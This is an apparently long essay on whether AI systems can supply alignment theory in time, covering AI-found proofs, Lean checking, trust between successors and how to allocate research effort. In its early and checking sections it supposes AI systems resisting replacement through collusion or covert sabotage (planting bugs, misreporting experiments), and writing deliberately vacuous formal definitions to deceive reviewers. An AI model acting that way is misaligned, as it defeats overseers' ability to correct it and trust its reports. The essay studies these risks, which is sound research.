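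An AI could try to avoid the danger by choosing improvements that don't change its goals, such as running on faster chips, using better tools, or making temporary copies that it deletes after each task. People take similar steps all the time without much fear of becoming someone else. Salib accepts that faster hardware would be relatively safe, but notes that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get it, which people would probably notice. He also thinks that a mind running vastly faster could develop different priorities. Even so, a long series of modest improvements might take an AI well beyond human ability, and by then it might know how to align a successor.

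The main objection is that developers, not AI systems, currently decide whether to build the next model. Claude helps build new versions of Claude because Anthropic's staff ask it to. If a model refused, its developer could retrain it or use a different one, and companies whose models cooperated would get ahead. Salib replies that AI systems might resist together, since programs that can read each other's code may find it easier to cooperate than people do. But every system would have to resist, including any that were indifferent to their successors' goals.

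A reluctant model could also resist covertly, by adding subtle bugs to the training code or reporting that a promising experiment had failed. Reviewers would then have to work out whether it had made a mistake or was trying to prevent its own replacement.

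## Whether AI systems can supply the missing theory in time

An AI system that is willing to help with alignment theory also has to be good at it. The work consists of finding definitions, proving theorems that use them, and judging whether the results capture what people care about. In 2025, for example, Demski and colleagues chose a definition of trust, proved that certain agents trust their later selves, and judged that one of their theorems, though correct, had little to do with trust.

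AI systems can now do much of the proving. There is less evidence on whether they can do the rest of the theoretical work, though that matters more for delegation.

### Proving theorems

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). AI systems found both proofs.

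The theorem is about two calculations on a square grid of numbers, called a matrix. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains them with a small example. If the top row is a, b and the bottom row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger matrix, both calculations use every product that takes one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds them all up, while the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. A matrix with 13 rows and 13 columns has

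13! = 6,227,020,800

such products. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination finds the determinant in roughly 13³ ≈ 2,200 steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so that the additions and multiplications it needs grow faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

A proof of this has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of, so showing that the known methods are slow isn't enough. A theorem about trusting successors is similar, because it must cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict.

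djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI alone, or people with heavy help from AI, have solved dozens of open math problems in the last few months. In mid-2025, the headline news was still that models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students.

In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of 4,000 open problems that it gave to one model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results, or 21%, are counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions. The paper very roughly estimates that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If every attempt cost $1,000 and only one in eleven worked, a result would cost about $11,000, far less than a mathematician's annual salary.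 Few people work on tiling, so even a modest budget could greatly increase the number of conjectures that somebody tries to prove.

### Made-up proofs

Before these results, Demski complained that models were worse than useless for technical work on tiling because they invented proofs that looked good but were wrong. He thought they could help a lot if they stopped doing this.

People can now catch invented steps automatically in proofs written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, and Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that none of the three had a Lean proof.

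Proof checkers can be faulty. In *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*, Shapira discusses a bug that let Lean accept a proof of a false statement. Using several checkers reduces this risk, and three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP.

The later results therefore answer Demski's complaint for any theorem that someone can state and prove in Lean, but not for the argument around the theorem. An AI could still invent a persuasive reason to believe one of the theorem's assumptions, and Lean doesn't check whether assumptions are realistic.

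### Research without a proof checker

The most impressive result in open-ended research comes from Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave a team of Claude agents a problem in AI safety. They had to find out how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The floor was the weak model's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The score was

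share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the floor is 60% of questions answered correctly and the ceiling is 80%. Two researchers recovered roughly 23% of the gap in about a week, which would bring the score to 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would bring it to 79.4%. They worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two researchers, and their computing cost about $18,000.

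The agents proposed the ideas and designed every experiment. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. An agent that gets a score can try an idea, check the score and try again, but nobody has a way to score how well a definition captures trust.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude chooses research steps well. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

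Those moments favoured the models, because Anthropic had picked cases where the researcher chose badly. In a control sample of 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring Claude. It also allows a rough calculation. If researchers choose badly at a fraction p of such moments, the model's suggestion is better more than half the time only when

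0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) > 0.5

which requires p to be above 68%. Some of the other suggestions may have been as good as the researcher's, so this probably undersells the models. Still, a researcher who is right more than a third of the time shouldn't hand over every decision.

Anthropic reports that Claude still falls well short when it has to choose goals. The company thinks people are better, for now, at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach.

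The company doubts that this will hold AI development back much. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas that change the whole field come years apart. Alignment theory may depend more on these rare ideas, because nobody can test a definition by scaling it up.

Claude's judgment may also improve. Anthropic points out that AI systems were once bad at explaining why a joke is funny and later became good at it. In mathematics, at least, a weakness can disappear quickly. Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that GPT-5.5 made little progress when he tried it on one of his favourite open problems. About a month later, OpenAI sent him a proof from a newer model.

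### Finding the right definitions

Someone who discussed tiling with Demski expected AI to become extremely good at proving theorems but was much more pessimistic about its ability to find good formal descriptions of ideas, as in the invention of logical induction. Demski replied that the two kinds of work overlap, because proving a new theorem often means coming up with a new concept.

The 2026 proofs partly support him. In October OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) says that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, thinks the main innovation is a new way of constructing a code. Root.cz reports that many of the November results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are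 grids of numbers that can have more than two dimensions. Because this framework works on several problems, other people can use it as a tool.

Some of the inventiveness comes from applying old ideas in unexpected places. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognises one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two of the October problems that he says could hardly be more different. Yuen thinks the proof he received goes beyond his own by using techniques that specialists in neighbouring subjects probably knew. Alignment theory borrows from logic, economics and the theory of computation, so an ability to carry ideas between fields could be very useful there.

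After OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, 28 Fields medalists warned in a letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter. The signatories now look too pessimistic about techniques. But OpenAI supplied all 4,000 questions for the October release, so the release is weak evidence that AI can find good questions.

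In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. By his account, reproduced in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he was combining two ideas that worked in a simple setting, and he steered both ideas to the right harder setting. Claude then went far beyond what he had contributed. A theorist might divide the work with Claude in a similar way, choosing how to model trust and leaving Claude to find out what follows from that choice.

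In all these cases, a new concept had to help prove a statement that mathematicians had already agreed on, and the proof would have failed if the concept had been useless. No such test exists for a definition of corrigibility. Aaronson, who is teaching a course on alignment theory, says the field has no accepted body of mathematical theory. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* doubts that it is feasible to direct newcomers to some parts of agent foundations. If people can't explain the problem to a mathematician, they probably can't write a good prompt about it for an AI system either.

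Puzzles can partly test a theory of choice. An agent following the theory should press green in the puzzle with two buttons, and it shouldn't put off building the second dam forever. An AI could propose thousands of theories and discard those that fail such puzzles much faster than people could. This helps less when people disagree about the right answer, as they do about whether to pay Omega after the coin lands heads.

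Scientists have often had to work for a long time without a decisive test. *Michael Nielsen*, Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the physicist, discusses how people recognise progress in those conditions. Patel gives the example of Aristarchus, who proposed in the third century BC that the Earth moves around the Sun. The ancient Athenians objected that the stars should then appear to shift, and nobody measured the shift until 1838. Astronomers had accepted the idea long before that, so people can sometimes tell that a theory is good without the obvious evidence. Developers could more easily train AI to do the same if anyone could say exactly how people do it.

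### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

Lean checks whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions and definitions, but not whether the formal statement matches the informal claim it is meant to express, or whether that claim is worth proving.

Suppose somebody asks an AI to prove that no successor an agent approves will ever resist being shut down. The AI writes the statement in Lean but accidentally defines "successor" so strictly that nothing could be one. Lean accepts the proof, because the theorem is true if there are no successors. A dishonest AI could write the same definition deliberately.

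With a famous problem, people can usually catch this. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, but people only need to read the final statement and the definitions it relies on to see what it proves. Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that the organisations behind Lean and its main library announced their full confidence in the proof a day after its release. A physics graduate student kept insisting that the code didn't prove the hypothesis. Specialists could settle the matter because mathematicians have agreed for over 150 years on what the hypothesis is.

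There is no agreed statement of corrigibility to compare a formal version with. The shutdown problem shows what can go wrong even when everyone is honest. Utility indifference removes an agent's incentive to press its own shutdown button or to prevent others from pressing it, and a proof checker such as Lean could confirm this. But the agent would also have no reason to keep the button working. Lean could confirm that too, but only after someone had noticed the problem and thought to check it.

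People need to understand a theory to ask the right questions about it, and a checked proof doesn't guarantee that they will. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes researchers using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing an explanation that others can follow. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, Moshkovitz found the paper full of unclear steps. She spent almost all her time on it for several weeks, working with other leading experts and with GPT-6 Astra, before giving talks to explain it.

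A few weeks is short compared with the years she had spent on the problem, and AI helped with both the proof and the explanation. But she and her colleagues already knew what the theorem meant and why it mattered. With a new theory of trust, people would also have to work out its meaning and importance, perhaps for many rival theories at once.

### Two markets for statements

Demski states the checking problem mathematically. He represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor, which treats its probabilities as prices in a market for statements, and AI progress as another. He then asks when the human inductor should trust the AI one.

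Write H(φ) for the price of a statement φ in the human market and A(φ) for its price in the AI market. One simple condition for trust is

H(φ | A(φ) = p) = p

This means that once people learn the AI's probability for a statement, they adopt it as their own.

Here is how people could come to do this without understanding the AI's reasoning. Suppose the AI gives many conjectures a price of 90 cents, the human market gives them 50 cents, and each pays $1 if it turns out to be true. The AI is right about how often this happens, so nine in ten are true. Anyone who sees the AI's prices and buys at 50 cents makes an average profit of

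0.9 × $1 − $0.50 = $0.40

A simple strategy like this can't keep making money from a logical inductor without limit. So if the human market takes account of the AI's prices, its own prices for such conjectures must move towards 90 cents.

The traders collect their money only when somebody settles the conjecture. Lean can settle many mathematical conjectures, so people can build a long record of how good the AI's judgment is in mathematics. But perhaps nobody will ever settle the statement "this is the right definition of corrigibility". The human and AI markets could disagree about it forever and both still be logical inductors.

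A good record on theorems also doesn't guarantee good judgment about definitions. An AI might be honest about every statement people can check and still mislead them about the few they can't. This would be a deliberate version of the general problem that an intelligent agent can break a pattern others rely on.

The model also leaves out some practical difficulties. Logical induction guarantees good prices only in the long run, not by any particular year. Humanity isn't a single market either, since people disagree about philosophy and don't have to bet on it. Demski starts with an agent that trusts itself and considers even that case difficult.

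### Which problems to hand over

AI assistance has to speed up the theory more than it speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. According to Shapira's notes, METR, which measures AI capabilities, found that research at Anthropic in October 2026 was progressing about twice as fast as before. A theory of trust is much harder to test than improvements to AI. Yudkowsky responded to the Riemann proof by saying that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI.

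Suppose a theory needs ten years of work at the current pace, and the deadline is six years away. If AI progress doubles in speed, the deadline is only three years away, so the theoretical work has to go more than three times as fast. If proving theorems is half of that work and AI reduces the time for it to nothing, the project still takes five years and finishes two years late. To meet the deadline, AI would also have to speed up the definitions and the checking.

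The Löbian obstacle looks like the easiest problem to delegate to AI, because theorists can state exactly what a proof-based agent has to prove before it approves a successor, and a computer can check a proposed solution. It is also the one people may never need to solve. The 2025 tiling theorems look almost as easy to delegate. People could ask an AI to prove them from an assumption weaker than faith in joint argmax, or to check the preliminary proof about probabilistic agents, which its author feared might contain serious mistakes. Today's models may already be able to do both.

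An updateless agent that learns by thinking longer is a harder case because nobody has decided what should count as an observation for it. AI could suggest answers and work out their consequences, but people would have to decide which consequences to accept.

The hardest problems to delegate to AI are defining corrigibility in a way that still applies when an AI's concepts change and working out when people should trust AI. An AI that solved either problem would be helping to write the test it had to pass. If people accepted its solution because it had been right about theorems, they would be trusting it on the point in dispute. To avoid that, they would need to understand the solution well enough to reject it if it was wrong.

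## How the timing of a problem should change present effort

A problem's deadline and lead time determine the latest date to start on it. Deciding what to work on next year is harder, because a year spent on one problem can't be spent on another. The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), when the median expert in one survey gave roughly human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2040.

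### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's reason for waiting is that the further away a danger is, the less people know about what would help. He imagines a researcher who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may then find that she worked on the wrong part of AI, or that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem without her.

Something like this happened with the Löbian obstacle, which theorists first studied in agents quite unlike the AI that people later built. If they had waited until 2020, they would probably have chosen a different starting point.

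Other work loses value if it waits. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it keeps going. Recruiting is best done early because recruits can recruit others. Ord thinks an hour of it could well produce a hundred later hours of work, although a field that grows too fast may lose sight of its purpose. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, meaning that people have to complete each stage before they begin the next, so adding people can't fully make up for a late start.

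Ord is least sure about serial depth, since the business examples he knows of need at most a couple of years' head start. Alignment theory may need more. Logical induction appeared in 2016, and ten years later theorists still haven't turned it into a satisfactory theorem about trusting successors.

In 2014 Ord guessed that specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He therefore recommended more recruiting and planning for a decade, and more of the research after that. That decade is over, and Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world if misaligned is now 2038, so his argument for delay is much weaker.

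He was not arguing against all early research. A field needs some results to find out which problems are real and to win academic respect. One of his readers added that people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about research.

### Early deadlines and crowded problems

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to favour problems that might become decisive soon. Only people working now can do much about a problem that becomes decisive in 2030, while many others will have a chance to work on one that becomes decisive in 2060.

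How much this matters depends on how quickly extra work loses its value. Cotton-Barratt considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows even roughly. If a problem might need ten researcher-years or ten thousand, going from 10 to 20 is about as likely to be enough as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success then rises with the logarithm of the total work, x, and one extra year adds an amount proportional to

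1/x

One researcher-year is worth a hundred times as much on a problem that will receive 10 researcher-years in total as on one that will receive 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt used this to compare two kinds of safety work. One prepares for human-level AI arriving soon (S), within twenty years of 2015. The other prepares for its arriving later (L), in the fifty years after that. The ratio of their values is

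v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here p is the chance of each case, n is how well today's work fits what people will turn out to need, and r is the total work that the problem will have received by the time they need the answer. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied estimates, and the medians give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

The researchers thought early AI was only about a fifth as likely as later AI. They still estimated that preparing for early AI was more than three times as valuable, mainly because they expected people to do only a tenth as much of that preparation in total.

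Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption, that work done today attracts more work tomorrow and keeps doing so until the deadline. Making a field 1% larger now leaves it 1% larger for good, so what matters most is how much work each problem has already received. The medians for this model give 0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66, which makes preparing for later AI about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI.

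The individual estimates differ widely. In the first model, using the lowest estimate for every term gives a ratio of 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt was hesitant to take the results at face value, and the 3.3 is too uncertain to base a career on. But the formula does show that a less likely problem can deserve more attention if hardly anyone else will work on it.

One of Ord's readers pointed out that the advantage of working early may cancel out, because whoever does the easy part of a problem first leaves only the hard part for later workers, who then achieve less. The advantage remains if the deadline comes before those later workers arrive.

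### An estimate for three problems

A similar calculation can compare problems with each other. The value of one more researcher-year spent on a problem now is roughly

P × N × D

P is the chance that the problem becomes decisive, N is the chance that nobody else solves it in time, and D is the chance that one more year makes the difference in that case. N also accounts for AI systems solving the problem, so if people can delegate it to them, N is the chance that other people fail multiplied by the chance that delegation fails.

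The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented inputs | Reading a model's concepts | Trusting a successor | The Löbian obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance it becomes decisive | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Chance other people fail to solve it | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Can people delegate it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that one more year makes the difference | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Lead time | 3 years | 10 years | 4 years |

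The table lists the first problem as impossible to delegate because people need at least a partial answer before they can safely hand over anything important. An extra year makes less difference to that problem because many people already work on it.

The next table gives the chances in a million that the extra year prevents a disaster. The deadline is twelve years away in the first two result columns and six years away in the last.

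| Invented example | Delegation works 90% of the time | Delegation works 50% of the time | 50%, with the nearer deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a model's concepts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Trusting a successor | 12 | 60 | 0 |
| The Löbian obstacle | 1.6 | 8 | 8 |

When delegation is 90% likely to work, reading a model's concepts ranks first. At 50%, trusting a successor is three times as valuable. A fall from 90% to 50% makes failure five times as likely, while a further fall to 10% wouldn't double the chance of failure. The ranking therefore depends more on how confident optimists are than on how doubtful pessimists are.

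If d is the chance that delegation works, the first two problems are equally valuable when

120 × (1 − d) = 20

which gives d ≈ 83%. Nobody can estimate the success of delegation well enough to tell 83% from 90%, so with these inputs the honest conclusion is that both problems deserve work.

Moving the deadline up to six years changes the ranking again. A theory of trust that takes ten years can't be ready by then, so a year spent on it has no value, and even the Löbian obstacle ranks above it. The nearer deadline would probably also make work on reading concepts more valuable, because other people would have less time to solve that problem, but the table doesn't include this effect.

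It also assumes that delegation fails independently of everything else. If delegation fails because the AI systems are willing to help but bad at theory, a theory developed by people would supply what they lack. But if it fails because the systems are hiding goals of their own, they may ignore even a good theory of how to choose a safe successor. The 60 is too high to the extent that the second kind of failure is likely.

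### Opposite conclusions from short timelines

The zero in the table is based on the assumption that an unfinished theory is useless. People who expect powerful AI to arrive soon disagree about this, and therefore about whether to continue slow theoretical work.

Yudkowsky has reportedly said that too little time is left for agent foundations to have a significant effect. MIRI gave a similar explanation when its agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024. The team existed because Soares and Yudkowsky sponsored it, but both had become increasingly pessimistic about getting significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

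They still think somebody has to solve alignment, but according to MIRI (2024), both believe that people shouldn't attempt the technical work at their current level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds onto computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. This is also a kind of delegation, to enhanced humans instead of AI, and it depends on halting AI development long enough to produce them.

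David Manheim, who surveyed the arguments for MIRI's research with Rice, thinks giving up on the theory is premature at best. He points out that short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed. That is true, but it does little to defend theory in particular, because a deadline six years away lowers the chances of a ten-year project much more than those of a two-year one.

Manheim's better argument is that there may be two deadlines. Regulation, limited deployment and human oversight might keep the first human-level systems under control, optimistically for a decade or two. He doubts that the same methods would work on something far more capable, so people would need better theory before anyone built it. If he is right and human-level AI arrives in 2030, researchers could still have until the 2040s to finish a theory of trust.

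Other people take short timelines as a reason to start at once, so that AI systems have something to finish. Suppose the theory needs ten years of work at a human pace and the deadline is six years away. AI systems able to do the work arrive after five years, and for the last year they work s times as fast as people. If people start now, the total amount of work done by the deadline is

5 + s years

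and if they wait for the AI systems, it is only s. Starting now therefore makes the difference only if s is at least 5 and less than 10. Below 5 the theory is late either way, and from 10 upwards the AI systems can do all of it themselves. Redwood Research's suggestion of more than 30 would put s well outside this range, at least for the parts of the work that don't have to wait for human judgment.

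A plan to do half of the theory early looks rather fragile if its only purpose is to save the AI systems time. But early work is also meant to produce people who can tell whether the AI systems' theory is any good, since theorists who have seen one definition of trust fail will know what to look for in the next.

### Waiting for a winter or a moratorium

One alignment researcher has suggested that agent foundations would be most useful in two situations. In the first, AI progress stalls for years (an "AI winter"), giving people time to design a highly reliable agent from the ground up. In the second, people build an alignment MVP and then impose a moratorium on anything more capable. The MVP works on aligning superintelligence while human overseers use the existing theory to evaluate its work.

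Someone else replied that this was a reason to wait. If a moratorium provides ten more years, theorists can begin a ten-year project then, but until they know they have that time, they should work on something that would be useful sooner. The same person found the point about human overseers the most persuasive argument for starting now, but was unsure how much weight to give it. A trained overseer can follow the theory if it mostly needs a lot of routine work with familiar concepts, but if it needs a series of breakthroughs that build on each other, the AI systems may soon be working with ideas that no overseer understands.

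Waiting for a moratorium also assumes that the field can start up quickly. In the discussion of MIRI's new strategy, one reader argued that researchers working on copying human minds need to be ready when a pause in AI development begins if the pause is short or fragile, whereas an indefinite pause would leave time to build the field from nothing. The same applies to agent foundations. If a moratorium lasted five years and training theorists took three, only two would be left for the theory.

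This makes MIRI's decision look odd, since MIRI wants a pause but stopped supporting some of the people who might use one. A reader of its June 2024 newsletter asked why it wouldn't at least sponsor their research. A staff member answered that MIRI's leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, but that he or she was glad the work existed. MIRI still sponsored some other alignment research. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, that reader decided the team would be better off raising its own money than staying in an organisation that wasn't hopeful about its work.

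### Dividing a hundred researchers

Alignment researchers can plan for a range of deadlines instead of choosing one. Ord gives an 80% chance that AI able to transform the world arrives between three and a hundred years from now, which leaves a 10% chance that it comes sooner and 10% that it comes later. Planning only for 2030, or only for 2060, would leave out most of that range.

He gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives first at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A theory that takes until 2038, his median date for transformative AI, keeps about half. Losing half is serious, but people often have one option that is several times better than the next, and it would still be the best at half its value.

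A commenter with shorter timelines disagreed, giving an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. That would make a five-year project half as valuable if it had to be finished by then. The commenter also argued that work aimed at short timelines tends to remain useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. Tools that read a model's concepts do seem likely to remain useful, but this is less clear for quick fixes to today's models, which may be obsolete in ten years.

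In a 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at short timelines has the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected. He still wants a balanced portfolio. He suspects that the world prepares too little for early AI, but that people who specialise in AI risk may be focusing on it too much.

Cotton-Barratt also preferred a portfolio of separate efforts to a single strategy meant to cover every case, and his assumption about extra work leads to a simple rule for the shares. Let w be the chance that a problem becomes decisive and delegation doesn't solve it, and let x be the number of people working on it. One more person adds value in proportion to

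w/x

If this is higher for one problem than for another, somebody should move. At the best division it is the same for every problem, so each problem gets people in proportion to its w. With the invented chances from the earlier example and the twelve-year deadline, 100 researchers divide like this:

| Invented example | Delegation works 90% of the time | Delegation works 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
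| Reading a model's concepts | 93 | 71 |
| Trusting a successor | 7 | 27 |
| The Löbian obstacle | Fewer than 1 | 2 |

Someone who is 90% sure that delegation will work should still want a few people on the successor problem, and someone who gives delegation even odds should still want most people to work on reading concepts. They would disagree about where to put roughly twenty researchers in a hundred, which is a much smaller disagreement than one over whether the successor problem can wait.

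The rule doesn't work for very small groups. One person working half-time on the Löbian obstacle will probably achieve nothing, so it would be better to give that problem a proper team for a while or not work on it at all. The rule also ignores differences in what researchers are suited to. Manheim argues that the people likely to contribute to mathematical alignment work are often not equally suited to experiments on neural networks, so moving them would gain less than the rule implies.

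Another argument for variety doesn't depend on dates. One response to Dewey's doubts about MIRI was that its research relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. If everyone else shared a mistaken assumption, somebody would already be working on an alternative. This argument supports continuing to fund an unusual line of research, but not giving it a large share of the money.

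### Who is doing the work

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives a rough picture of how researchers actually divide.

| Line of research | Outputs listed | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how networks compute their answers | 33 | 100–200 |
| Finding what a model knows but doesn't state | 9 | 20–40 |
| Theories of shared concepts, such as natural latents | 10 | 1–10 |
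| Using AI to supervise the improvement of other AI | 8 | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents | 4 | 1–10 |

The small number in the fourth row is the hardest to defend. AI systems already help build their successors, and researchers can study the results experimentally without waiting for a new theory. AI companies may have more people working on this than the reviewers could find, but the problem looks both urgent and uncrowded, and Cotton-Barratt's formula gives such problems higher priority.

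Almost no researchers were left working on tiling. When MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research, one staff member disagreed and wanted it to keep a substantial focus on research, including theory that could support safety standards. MIRI considered giving the research team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided it was best to part ways.

Demski lost his job in the change. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that he had no grant yet and had set up a page where people could pay him directly. A reader calculated that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest tier to earn a salary. Later that year, while recruiting for an unpaid project, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

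Four people joined that project in spring 2025, and two of them, Hsia and Rapoport, co-authored the 2025 theorems with Demski. This is the kind of growth Ord had in mind. If even one of the four stays in the field for ten years, Demski's few months of teaching will have led to far more research than he could have done alone in those months.

Several members of the old MIRI team sought a new institutional base at AFFINE, the Agent Foundations Field Network. AFFINE applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on their behalf but received relatively little, and as a result many of them kept applying for money separately. MATS now lists Demski as a research scientist at AFFINE, and he took on trainees through MATS in the summer of 2026.

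Other theorists have broader support. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AI, has the equivalent of three full-time researchers. Its funders include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and two British government bodies, the research agency ARIA and the AI Security Institute (AISI).

AISI also invites work on such questions through its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* asks for guarantees about agents that could run on the hardware used for the most capable AI, rather than about ideals such as Solomonoff induction. For example, it asks whether an agent can favour simple explanations and still calculate its best plan in a reasonable time. Some systems call other models and run code as part of their own reasoning, and AISI wants a method that learns what such an internal program does, with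 a proven limit on how badly the method can perform. Both problems come from the theory of ideal and reflective agents, but a solution to either could apply to systems people already use.

Research on tiling still depends heavily on funding for one person, Demski. In January 2026, according to *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, he had money for that year and was looking for more for 2027.
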